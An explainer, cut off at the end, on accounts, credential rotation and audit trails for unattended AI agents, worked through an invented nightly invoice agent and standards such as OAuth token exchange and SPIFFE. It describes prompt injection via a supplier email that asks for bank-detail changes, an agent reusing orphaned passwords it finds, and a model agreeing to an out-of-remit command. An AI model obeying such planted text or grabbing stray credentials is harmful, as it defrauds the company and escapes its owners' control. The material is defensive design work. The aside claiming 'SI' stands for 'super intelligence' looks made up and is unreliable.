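# Service accounts for autonomous AI workflows: permissions, credential rotation and audit trails

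## Accounts, credentials and logs when no person is present

A service account is a computer account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Companies have long used service accounts for routine jobs such as backups and nightly reports. They now also need them for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose which tools to call in pursuit of a goal. Many agents work alongside a person who can watch them, but others start on a schedule or in response to an event and carry out the whole job with nobody present. An autonomous workflow is a job carried out in this second way, and a run is one execution of it, from trigger to end.

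Large vendors already offer AI workflows that run with no person present. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announces one such product. A developer configures a job once, and it then runs on Anthropic's machines at a set hour, after a call from another program, or in response to an event. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has an equivalent. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* lists events that can start an agent, including a new file in a folder, a finished task and the passing of a set amount of time.

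Whoever sets up an unattended job must decide which account it will use. Nobody will be there to type a password, so the agent must already hold a credential or be able to fetch one. A credential is anything a program presents to prove its identity or permissions, such as a key, token or certificate.

### An invoice agent that starts at 02:00

Take a company whose agent starts every night at 02:00. It reads the emails that suppliers have sent, matches about 400 invoices to purchase orders (the company's own records of what it agreed to buy, and at what price) and posts payment proposals, which finance staff approve or reject in the morning. It has five tools:

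- the mailbox, where the invoices arrive;
- the order database, which holds the purchase orders;
- the supplier register, with each supplier's name, address and bank account;
- the payment queue, where the agent posts its proposals;
- the model API, the interface through which the agent's software sends text to the language model and gets a reply.

The company is invented, but its agent resembles Microsoft's Payables Agent. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the product monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, matches them to known vendors and drafts purchase invoices, which it never posts without a person's approval. It handles up to 100 emails a day. If each email contains one invoice, that limit is a quarter of the invented agent's load.

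At 02:00 a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times, launches the agent. The agent fetches its credentials, then sends the model its standing instructions and a description of the tools. The model replies with a structured request, perhaps for all unread messages in the mailbox. The agent's software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows this as a loop that may repeat many times in one job. If each invoice takes one lookup in the order database, one in the supplier register and one posting to the payment queue, the agent makes 1,200 calls overnight to process 400 invoices.

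Each service that the workflow calls keeps its own log. The payment queue records the time, the operation and the caller, whose name it takes from the credential. The request might not include the email that led the model to make it, or the name of the person who set up the job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, traces much of the difficulty to the fact that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

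### Who is asking, and what they may do

A principal is any person, organisation or program whose authority a system recognises and can limit. In the payment queue, the finance clerk is one principal and the invoice agent can be another. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request. For example, the queue checks the agent's certificate to confirm that the caller is the invoice agent. Authorization determines whether that principal may do what it asks, so the queue might let the agent post a proposal but not approve one. Surapani and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two, which people often confuse, because a service can identify an agent correctly and still have no grounds for letting it act.

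If the company creates an account named "invoice-agent" that can read one mailbox and post to one queue, that is a service account. A service account is a kind of non-human identity, meaning any identity used by software rather than a person.

An API key is a long secret string that a service issues and then accepts as authorization. The invoice agent sends one with every call to the model API. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, points out that a static key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can make the same calls. Bearer tokens have the same weakness. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines them as tokens that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. But bearer tokens usually expire. The sample token in that standard lasts 3,600 seconds, so if the agent fetched one like it at 02:00, a thief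 could not use it after 03:00.

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. The main specification, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), uses the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in at an authorization server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token, so the service never receives her password. The token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. For the invoice agent, a sensible scope would cover reading messages in the invoice mailbox but not sending any.

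The woman with the photographs is there to approve the request, but nobody is there to approve one from a workflow that runs at 02:00. For more than a decade, OAuth has also had a proper way to log in an unattended program, called the client credentials grant. The program authenticates itself to the authorization server and receives a token under an arrangement that somebody made beforehand. A later extension, token exchange, is for programs that act on behalf of somebody else.

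### How an agent differs from a scheduled script

The company could have written an ordinary script for its invoices. The script would open the mailbox, read the order number from a fixed place on each invoice, run the same database query every time and post the result. An administrator could read the code, list everything the script touches and grant access to only those things. A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, argues that fixed, long-lived credentials were acceptable when a service "only ever did what it was coded to do".

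No such list exists for the agent. When an invoice arrives with no order number, the model may search the mailbox for earlier correspondence, try the supplier's former name, or go through last year's orders. The company uses an agent because nobody could have written down every such step. Like a script, though, the invoice agent is limited to the tools it has been given, even if the order, number and content of its calls can vary. Microsoft says that an agent in Copilot Studio cannot make up a new action and picks only from those its author defined. A single general-purpose tool can greatly widen the range of things an agent can do. Anthropic's scheduled runs can execute shell commands, which are direct instructions to the operating system. They can also read from and write to every outside service the owner has connected, unless the owner removes some.

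Text that an agent reads can also change what it does. The company's instructions and the body of a supplier's email both reach the model as text, so an email can contain an instruction meant for the agent, such as a request to replace the supplier's bank account in the register before processing the attached invoice. If the model complies, this is a prompt injection, in which text that should be treated only as data redirects the agent. The attacker does not need to break in or steal a key, because the agent calls the supplier register with its own valid credential. If that credential permits changes to bank details, the register makes the change. Surapani and colleagues note that a mailbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

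Vendors try to mark which text is untrusted. When another program starts one of Anthropic's scheduled runs and passes along some text, Anthropic wraps that text in a block labelled as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it unless the owner's saved prompt says to. The label helps, but the model still has to heed it, and an invoice agent cannot ignore the contents of invoices. Surapani and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that a system should treat a model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

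In Anthropic's unattended runs, a separate classifier model normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. After repeated blocks, the run stops and waits for someone to respond, which may take several hours if the job starts at 02:00.

Another risk is that an agent may find keys and tokens that people have left unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may come across an orphaned credential, one that still works although nobody looks after it, and use it to gain more access. For example, the invoice mailbox might hold a two-year-old message from the IT department with a database password in it. A script would pass over that message, but an agent looking for a missing order number could read it and try the password. NIST's post gives no figures for how often this happens.

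### The clerk's login

Suppose a finance clerk set up the company's agent in an afternoon. She connected the mailbox, the database, the register and the queue under her own login, and left the credentials where the agent could read them. Some weeks later, a colleague notices that a supplier's bank account changed at 02:14 on a Thursday. The register's log has the clerk's name beside the change. The entry would be the same whether the agent made the change after reading a forged email, somebody used her stolen password, or she did it herself from home.

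This is impersonation, in which the agent acts under another principal's identity and the logs show only that principal. The agent also gets all the clerk's permissions, which could include approving payments it proposes. In 2012, Hardt listed the drawbacks of lending a program one's login as the reasons for OAuth. The program has to store the password, it gets far broader access than it needs, and the owner cannot revoke its access without also revoking access for every other program that uses the same password.

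The company might instead have reused an account that already runs the backups and a nightly sales report. Nobody reading the log would then blame an innocent person, but they couldn't tell which job had acted either. The account would need the combined permissions of all three jobs, and anyone who disabled it in an emergency would stop the backups too. The *SC Media* commentary describes an account of this type, with administrator rights and a token that "rotates whenever someone remembers". It reports that 29 million secrets were exposed in public code on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in 2025, and that leaked credentials for AI services rose by 81%. These figures suggest that long-lived keys are dangerous, but they don't measure how many agents run on shared accounts.

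Some products are designed to have agents act through a person's own accounts. According to Anthropic's documentation, whatever a scheduled run does through the owner's connected accounts "appears as you", so code changes carry the owner's GitHub name and Slack messages come from the owner's account. Anthropic does give the owner a session record for each run, and the agent puts its code on branches whose names begin with "claude/" unless the owner instructs otherwise in the prompt. But an investigator who starts from GitHub's or Slack's log must first suspect that an agent was involved, and then get the session record from the owner.

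Similarly, Microsoft's event triggers could long use only the credentials of the person who built the agent, and Microsoft warned that other users might reach data through those credentials. A Microsoft notice, reposted by the website itelio, announced a preview from 30 July 2026 of triggers that use the end user's credentials instead. This should reduce the risk of users reaching data through the builder's access, though the credentials still belong to a person.

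This arrangement has advantages, because the person's existing permissions limit what the agent can do, someone is clearly answerable for it, and the company has no new account to maintain. Microsoft's Payables Agent instead has its own user identity in the accounting system and, by default, only the permissions that invoice processing requires. It is still not fully separate from a person's account. According to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*, the agent runs as a background task "in the context of that user" who activated it, and needs access to the shared mailbox in that context.

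If the agent had its own account, the log would at least show the agent's name beside the change at 02:14. The company would still have to decide what the account may do, when nobody can list the agent's actions in advance, and how long the agent's credentials should work before they expire or somebody replaces them. It would also need to know what it could prove afterwards about which run changed the bank details, and on whose authority. Booth and colleagues put versions of all three questions out for public comment in February 2026.

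## The view that an agent should run as an ordinary service account

The simplest way to keep the clerk's name off a change like the one at 02:14 is to create an account called "invoice-agent", give it only the permissions the job needs, and manage it like any other service account. Supporters point out that companies have run unattended software for decades, and that most of the credential problems now seen with agents occurred first with ordinary programs.

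### Old failures and existing remedies

NIST argued much of this case in its August 2026 post on agent identity. In it, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo criticise five habits: sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys, granting them broad access, running them under people's local accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. They write that many of these problems have troubled identity management for decades. Relying too heavily on approval fails because people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

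Fisher and Galluzzo also argue that the essential remedies already exist. An authorization server can issue a narrowly scoped token that only one named service will accept. It can also issue a sender-constrained token, which a thief cannot use without the rightful user's private key. They advise companies to start by checking their existing accounts and credentials against current standards. Their August post could cite only a draft on protecting tokens from misuse, but NIST (2026) published final guidelines on the subject in September.

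Creating a new class of identity for agents could delay the use of these remedies. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, complain that many teams are inventing their own schemes for agents without knowing what already exists, which duplicates work and makes products incompatible. Their paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and its six authors work for companies that include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. One section is titled "Agents are workloads" (a workload is any running piece of software), and the draft proposes no new protocols. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and continued it under a new name, though adoption only means that the group has agreed to work on it. If the invoice company waits for a new class of identity, its agent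 will keep using the clerk's login in the meantime.

Privileged access management tools give administrators powerful access for a short time and record what they do with it. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) similarly argues, despite its title, that these tools already cover what agents need. Okta, which sells them, describes a demonstration in which an agent investigated a server without standing credentials for it. Okta's software created a temporary account on the server, issued a short-lived certificate, and removed the account when the session ended. It also limited which commands the operating system would accept. In testing, the model eventually agreed to analyse a map of a process's memory, which was outside its remit, but the operating system blocked the command. This single demonstration in the vendor's own lab is evidence that such a control can work, but it provides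 little evidence of how reliably it does.

Neither NIST nor Okta holds the view in full. Okta wants access records to name both the agent and the person directing it. An analyst had to sign in before Okta's demonstration could begin, so the same setup can't be used directly for a job that starts at 02:00 with nobody there to sign in. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to "the user or system operating the agent". The words "or system" allow for a scheduled job with no user behind it.

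### What a well-kept account requires

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to argue against the view. A team in a hurry gives a procurement agent an existing service account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that breach company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and altered supplier bank details. Bradshaw blames, among other things, flat permissions, long-lived credentials and the lack of a named sponsor.

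Those are mostly the faults of a badly managed service account, as a defender of service accounts would point out. But Bradshaw also complains that nobody had declared how much the agent could do on its own, and that the evidence was scattered across chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs. Managing the account better would not organize that evidence.

Managing accounts properly starts with giving each workflow its own account in each environment, or separate copy of the company's systems. If the invoice agent has one account for testing and another for production, a developer trying out new instructions in the test system cannot post a real payment proposal. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* says that sharing an account "destroys traceability".

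The account also needs a stated purpose so that an administrator can check each permission against it. In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. It can read the ticket queue but write only to the routing and label fields. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent needs to read suppliers' bank details but never to change them. With read-only access to the register, its attempt to change them at 02:14 would have failed regardless of what the email said.

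An agent's service account needs someone responsible for it. Entrust recommends naming both a business owner and a technical owner when the company creates the identity, then confirming periodically that they are still the right people. Owners change jobs, and an agent that runs at night can continue for months without anyone noticing that its owner has left. Owners also need to be able to stop the agent. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at a US government technology event in October that employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch".

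No person should be able to log in with the account. Disabling interactive login, meaning sign-in through a login screen or command window, prevents staff from using the agent's identity and makes any attempt to do so a warning sign.

The company should record all this in an inventory of its non-human identities. The invoice agent's entry might read:

- **Account:** invoice-agent-prod, production only, no interactive login
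- **Purpose:** match supplier invoices to purchase orders and post payment proposals
- **Sponsor:** the head of accounts payable, with a named engineer as technical owner
- **Access:** read the invoice mailbox, order database and supplier register; post to the payment queue; call the model API
- **Trigger:** scheduler, daily at 02:00
- **Next review:** 1 March, or earlier if either owner changes jobs

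When the company retires the workflow, the entry serves as a checklist. An administrator has to delete the account and its permissions in all five services so that no orphaned credentials remain. Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, an existing standard for automatically creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, could do the same for agents.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a program

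The account still has to authenticate to each service, and a password stored in a configuration file could be stolen. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform verify what a program is and where it runs, then issue it an identity. Kasselman and colleagues recommend SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used standard for workload identity. The SPIRE software implements it with a central server and a helper program on each machine.

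For the invoice agent, the process would go as follows:

1. **Registration.** An administrator gives the SPIRE server a name for the program, such as `spiffe://company.example/prod/invoice-agent`, and the conditions for receiving it. The program might have to run on one of the finance department's machines, under a particular operating-system user and from a particular container image, which is a packaged copy of the software.
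2. **Node attestation.** When a machine starts up, its helper sends the server evidence of which machine it is. In a cloud data centre, this can be a statement that carries the cloud provider's digital signature. The server checks the evidence and gives the helper an identity of its own.
3. **Process attestation.** At 02:00 the invoice agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over a connection inside the machine. It presents no password. The helper learns from the operating system which process is asking, looks up facts such as its user and container image, and compares them with the registration.
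4. **Issue.** If the facts match, the program receives a short-lived identity document that contains its SPIFFE name. One type is a certificate with a matching private key. Another is a signed token.
5. **Renewal.** A SPIRE certificate lasts an hour by default. The helper obtains a new one, with a new key, about halfway through that time. If an administrator deletes the registration, the renewals stop.

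The program can then open an encrypted connection to the order database, with each side presenting a certificate. This lets the database verify the caller's name, but the company must still decide what the caller may do. If a proxy sits between them, the certificate may identify the agent only to the proxy. For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues describe signed messages that carry proof of identity through to the service.

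They also require that the language model never have access to the credentials. The agent's software holds the key and makes the connection, so a hostile email cannot make the model reveal the key, though it can still make the model request a harmful action.

SPIRE checks facts about a process, such as its user and container image, but usually not the agent's instructions. If one general-purpose program runs fifty workflows under the same user and from the same image, all fifty may get the same identity. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes running each agent in its own environment, much like a container, and attaching the identity and capabilities to that environment. This is harder when the agent runs on a vendor's machines, where the customer cannot install SPIRE and depends on whatever proof of identity the vendor supplies.

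### Temporary cloud access without a stored key

An agent may need services from a cloud provider that does not recognize the company's SPIFFE names. Programs have traditionally reached such services with a permanent access key. Workload identity federation replaces that key with temporary credentials, which the cloud provider issues in exchange for an identity document from a system it is configured to trust.

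Say the company keeps last year's orders in storage at AWS. An administrator first registers the company's SPIRE installation with AWS as a trusted issuer and tells AWS where to find the public keys for checking SPIRE's signatures. The administrator then creates a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions with no password or permanent key. The role gives read access to the old orders, and its trust policy restricts it to the invoice agent's SPIFFE name.

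During the run, the agent's software requests a signed token addressed to AWS from SPIRE. It sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service with the name of the role it needs and a label for the session. AWS checks the signature against SPIRE's public key, confirms that the token has not expired and is addressed to AWS, and compares the SPIFFE name in it with the trust policy. If all the checks pass, AWS returns temporary credentials, which last an hour by default. The software uses them to read the old orders, so the machine doesn't need a stored AWS key. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer similar exchanges.

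The exchange has some weak points. The signed token is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it before it expires can make the same exchange. A trust policy that is too broad, such as one that accepts any program in the finance department, would also let the wrong workflow take on the role.

Other services accept only a static API key. For these, Thakker recommends a proxy that checks the agent's identity and adds the key to each request, so the agent never holds it. He warns that if the proxy attaches the key to any request the agent makes, a hijacked agent can misuse it freely, and that if all agents share one key behind the proxy, they look identical in the service's log.

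### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is trying to establish how far existing standards can be applied to agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper lists SPIFFE, SPIRE and OAuth among the standards the project might use. It covers agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources.

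Booth and colleagues asked which details an agent's identity must contain, whether those details should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also asked how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how the agent could prove its authority for a specific action. For auditing, they asked how to make logs of an agent's actions and intent tamper-proof, and how to link those actions to a person's authorization.

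*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses, which is evidence of wide interest, though not of agreement. In October, NIST published ten design principles that drew on the responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST concedes that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle, which weakens the strongest form of the claim that the remedies already exist.

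In mid-November 2026, the project was still at an early stage. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The centre had released a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples, but companies choosing accounts for their agents now have neither.

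### One account, many runs

If the invoice agent runs once a night under its own account, it makes 365 runs and about 438,000 calls a year, all under the same name. An investigator can usually pick out the right run from the time of the call. But if the company starts a run whenever an email arrives, dozens may overlap, and a call logged at 02:14 could belong to any of them.

The account name also doesn't identify the instructions behind a run. If somebody edited the agent's standing instructions, the same program would still start on the same machine and receive the same SPIFFE name. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking it again at every critical operation. These checks would detect an altered program or a substituted model. A company could also sign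 the standing instructions, but it couldn't sign in advance inputs that arrive later, such as a supplier's email.

The lack of a named person on the account matters more for some jobs than for others. Thakker distinguishes agents that work for the whole business from agents that carry out a request for a single employee. He would give an agent doing a business job, such as the nightly invoice run, its own identity and permissions. Nobody requested Thursday's run in particular, and the sponsor is responsible for the whole workflow.

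Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several principals within a single task. An invoice agent would do so if department heads could leave it requests to handle overnight. The payment queue would then record "invoice-agent" for every request, and a department head might use the agent to get supplier details she has no permission to see.

Defenders of service accounts can answer part of this by giving each run its own name. The AWS exchange already lets the agent's software set the session label to something like "run-20261119-0200", which AWS records next to the role for calls made in that session. The permissions stay attached to the role, so the administrator doesn't have to rewrite them every night. A new SPIFFE name for each run would be more awkward because, as Kasselman and colleagues note, authorization decisions and audit records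 rely on a stable identifier.

A session label is only as reliable as the software that sets it, because AWS does not check with the company's scheduler that the run exists. A faulty or hijacked program could therefore use another run's label. The label also does not automatically reach other systems. If the supplier register records only the account name, the investigator still has to match its entries to runs by time.

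Even if every log were labeled correctly, the investigator could trace the change only to a particular run. To find out which of about 400 emails led to the change at 02:14, or who edited the instructions on Wednesday, she would need the agent's own records and the history of its configuration. If the company wants the register's log to record a person as well as the agent, the agent must present a credential that identifies both, which an ordinary service account does not have.

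## The view that an agent needs its own kind of identity, tied to a person

Supporters of a separate identity for agents want the credential to name both the agent and the person it acts for. A service that received the credential could then log which run made a call and on whose authority.

The fullest argument for this view is *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for signing in to websites and applications. South contends that traditional service accounts do not suit agents. A workload identity establishes what a program is, which for a script nearly determines what it will do. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, so South would add the model, its version and its capabilities to the identity. If the invoice company switched to a new model, the payment queue could hold the agent's proposals for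 closer review until somebody had tested the model.

South also wants to stop agents from acting under their users' identities, because this leaves, in the paper's words, a "black hole for accountability". A service account has the opposite defect, since it identifies the agent but not the user.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under their principle of traceable identity, an organisation should be able to tell which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and short-lived, limited credentials that it cannot pass on. They would have the agent's developer build in a way for it to carry proof of who authorised it, the company that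 deploys it check its identity again when the model changes, and the cloud provider tie its credentials to the environment where it runs.

Such broad agreement is some evidence for the view, but Bengio and colleagues cite the OpenID Foundation's paper for their account of delegation, so the two documents are not independent. Neither South's paper nor the Singapore principle includes data on whether companies resolve incidents faster when agents' credentials name a person.

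South also expects most companies to begin with an "enhanced service account", an ordinary workload identity with details of the model added. Defenders of service accounts could accept that, so the main disagreement is over whether the credential must also name a person.

### Acting as someone and acting for someone

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation, and the clerk's borrowed login is an example of impersonation. An impersonation token can still be limited to one operation, one minute or a single use. A company that gave the invoice agent such a token in the clerk's name would have reduced the harm the agent could do, but the register's log would still show only the clerk.

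With delegation, the program keeps its own identity. The token shows that the program is using some of the user's rights on her behalf, so a service can log both. The IETF finished this standard in 2020, before today's agents existed.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

Suppose that at 16:00 on Wednesday the clerk asks the invoice agent to match one disputed invoice again without waiting for the nightly run. She is signed in, which makes this the easy case. The exchange has five steps:

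1. **The clerk's token.** The finance application where she signed in passes a token about her to the agent's software. This is the subject token, the evidence of whom the agent is acting for. It can include a "may_act" field that names the invoice agent as her permitted representative.
2. **The agent's token.** The agent's software obtains a token about itself, for instance from SPIRE. This is the actor token.
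3. **The request.** The software sends both tokens to the company's authorization server and asks for a new one that lets it post a proposal to the payment queue. It also authenticates itself. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.
4. **The decision.** The server validates both tokens, looks at "may_act" and applies the company's policy. It can grant a narrower scope than the software requested, but it must then state the scope in its reply.
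5. **The new token.** The server returns a signed token that names both the clerk and the agent. The software presents it to the payment queue along with the proposal.

The new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/prod/invoice-agent",
    "run": "run-20261118-1600"
  },
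  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "proposals:create",
  "exp": 1795018200
}
```

- **iss** (issuer) is the authorization server that created the token.
- **sub** (subject) is the clerk, whose authority the agent is using.
- **act** (actor) is the agent. The standard allows extra details about the actor, and this company has added its own "run" field to identify the run.
- **aud** (audience) is the payment queue, the only service that should accept the token.
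- **scope** lets the agent create proposals but not approve them.
- **exp** (expiry) is a time in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is 16:10 UTC on 18 November 2026, ten minutes after the clerk's request.

A company can adopt token exchange and still have logs that name only the clerk. If the agent's software sends her token without its own, the server cannot include the agent's identity in the new token, and the result is impersonation. Even when the software sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both. A payment queue that is not built to read the "act" field will normally ignore it. The company therefore has to check what each service logs.

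The clerk's name in the token also does not prove that she wanted a particular action. She asked the agent to match one invoice. If hidden text in that invoice leads the model to propose the wrong amount, the token will still name her as the subject.

### When one agent calls another

Say the invoice agent cannot find the supplier and asks a separate research agent to trace the firm's former name. The research agent exchanges the token it receives for one that the supplier register will accept. The part of the new token that identifies the parties might read:

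```json
{
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/prod/research-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/prod/invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the agent now making the call, and the most deeply nested one acted first. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as "informational only", so the register must base its access decision only on the top-level fields, such as the clerk's identity and the scope, and on the current actor, which is the research agent.

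The register therefore cannot widen the research agent's access on the grounds that the trusted invoice agent called it, or turn it away on the grounds that a suspicious agent appears further back in the chain. The authorization server has to impose any such limit when it sets the scope of the new token. South wants the scope to shrink with every handover, a practice known as scope attenuation. Token exchange allows this, but the company has to write the policy that enforces it.

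The chain is also an unreliable record. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating it. Their draft offers six formats, including one that discloses the full chain and one that discloses only the current actor. Some software also adds an agent's name again if the same agent makes a second exchange, perhaps to reach a different service, so three levels of nesting may represent only two agents.

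South describes token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent make a more restricted copy of its own token without contacting the server. This saves time when an agent hands work to many helpers. But if the clerk later withdraws her permission, there is no clear way to cancel the copies the helpers already hold.

### Services run by another company

The payment queue accepts tokens from the company's own authorization server. If an outside vendor hosts the supplier register, the vendor will have its own authorization server. In the usual OAuth process, the clerk would approve the connection on a consent screen. The company's identity provider, the system through which its employees sign in, would have no record of the connection.

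*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes routing such connections through the identity provider. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed token in the format shown above.) When the clerk signs in, the agent's software receives a signed statement of her identity. It exchanges this statement at the identity provider for a grant addressed to the vendor's authorization server. The identity provider applies rules set by the company's administrator, so the clerk sees no consent screen. The software then presents the grant to the vendor's server, which checks that the grant is addressed to it and names the software. The server applies its own policy and issues an access token, possibly with a narrower scope. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token a day.

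This would give the company one place to see and block its agents' connections to outside services. It does less to identify the agents. The grant must name the user and the client application, but the "act" field is optional, and the draft leaves actor-token handling to later extensions. If one application hosts thirty agents, the vendor's log may show the clerk and the application but not which agent made the call.

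The proposal is a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, not a finished standard. Version 04 is dated 21 May 2026 and expires on 22 November unless a newer version replaces it.

Transaction Tokens, another OAuth draft, are for requests that pass through several services inside one company. When a request arrives, a token service creates a short-lived signed token with a transaction identifier, the subject and fixed details of the request. Each internal service checks the token and passes it on. For the disputed invoice, the details could include the invoice number. The order database and the payment queue could then log the same transaction identifier, and neither would have to rely on another service to report who made the request and why.

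Transaction Tokens had not become a standard by April 2026. That month, McGuinness (2026) noted in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth had no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across Transaction Tokens, access tokens and the signed grants that programs exchange for them. McGuinness, who also co-wrote the identity assertion draft, proposed a common format. A company that builds on these drafts now may have to change its tokens later.

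### Nobody signed in at 02:00

The clerk's request at 16:00 came with fresh evidence of her identity, but the nightly run has no such evidence. To authorize that run, the company can rely on a user's earlier consent, have a sponsor approve the job in advance, or give the agent its own authority.

With **stored consent**, the clerk approves the job once, during the day, and the agent's software keeps a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can trade for short-lived ones. Jones and colleagues say a token exchange does not usually produce a refresh token, but they allow one for work that continues in the user's absence. Parecki and colleagues allow identity providers to accept a refresh token in place of a new sign-in but do not require it. If the provider accepts one, the agent can obtain a grant in the clerk's name at 02:00.

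The job then depends on the clerk's employment. Under the identity assertion draft, the provider should use her current details and the current policy whenever it issues a grant, and the scope cannot exceed what the refresh token covers. If she moves to payroll, the agent may lose access to the supplier register although its own work has not changed, and it will not gain access to payroll. If she leaves and the IT department disables her account and revokes the refresh token, the next request should fail and 400 invoices will wait. But if she leaves at noon, a day-long access token issued at 02:00 that morning could keep working until 02:00 the next day. If nobody disables her account, the agent may keep using her authority after she has left.

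The head of accounts payable, as sponsor, signs a standing mandate, which is a dated statement of what the agent may do each night. It might allow proposals of up to €20,000 each, to registered suppliers only, until 1 March. The authorization server would check that the mandate is still valid before issuing tokens for a run. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, uses a comparable arrangement for purchases. The user signs an "Intent Mandate" with her conditions, and the agent can later approve a purchase on her behalf if the purchase meets them exactly.

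It is less obvious whom the agent's token should name as its subject. If it names the sponsor, the agent acts with her rights, which may include approving payments, and only the token's scope stops it from using that one. Many finance departments also forbid people to approve their own proposals, and a payment queue that enforces this rule might treat all 400 proposals as hers and stop her from approving any. It would be cleaner to name the agent as the subject and put the mandate's reference number in an extra field. Jones and colleagues define no field for a sponsor or a mandate, so the company would have to create one and configure each service to log it.

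If the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, her mandate need not end at once, because she signed it for the department, but the company needs a rule for what happens next. Bengio and colleagues call for clear policies on whether credentials expire, transfer or need new authorisation when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. Automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager would let the agent keep processing invoices, but the manager might know nothing about it. Immediate expiry would stop the work whenever a sponsor resigned. For an agent that proposes payments, a reasonable compromise would be to give a successor two weeks to read and sign the mandate, and to suspend the agent if nobody has signed by then.

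The company can also grant permissions directly to the agent. Jones and colleagues note that a principal acting on its own behalf is not impersonating anyone or using delegated rights. The token's subject would be the invoice agent, and the token would have no "act" field, much like a token for an ordinary service account.

South accepts that some agents need an identity that lasts beyond a user's session. One example in the paper is an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, HR record and benefits. It must authenticate long after the person who started the job has signed out. If that person changes jobs or leaves, the agent's access stays the same. This makes the arrangement dependable, but it also means agents can outlast their owners. South warns that a lasting identity is a valuable target for attackers, and that the company would need to remove a compromised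 one from every connected system.

The agent's own authority combined with a standing mandate seems to suit the nightly run best, since the company needs the run even when staff change. Stored consent makes more sense when a department head leaves a request at 18:00 for the agent to handle overnight, because the agent should see only what she is allowed to see.

An agent that does both jobs in one night must keep their results separate. South gives the example of an agent that uses a chief financial officer's access to answer questions in a shared chat channel and reveals salaries to everyone in it. No widely used protocol limits a shared agent to the information that all its users are allowed to see.

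### Products already on the market

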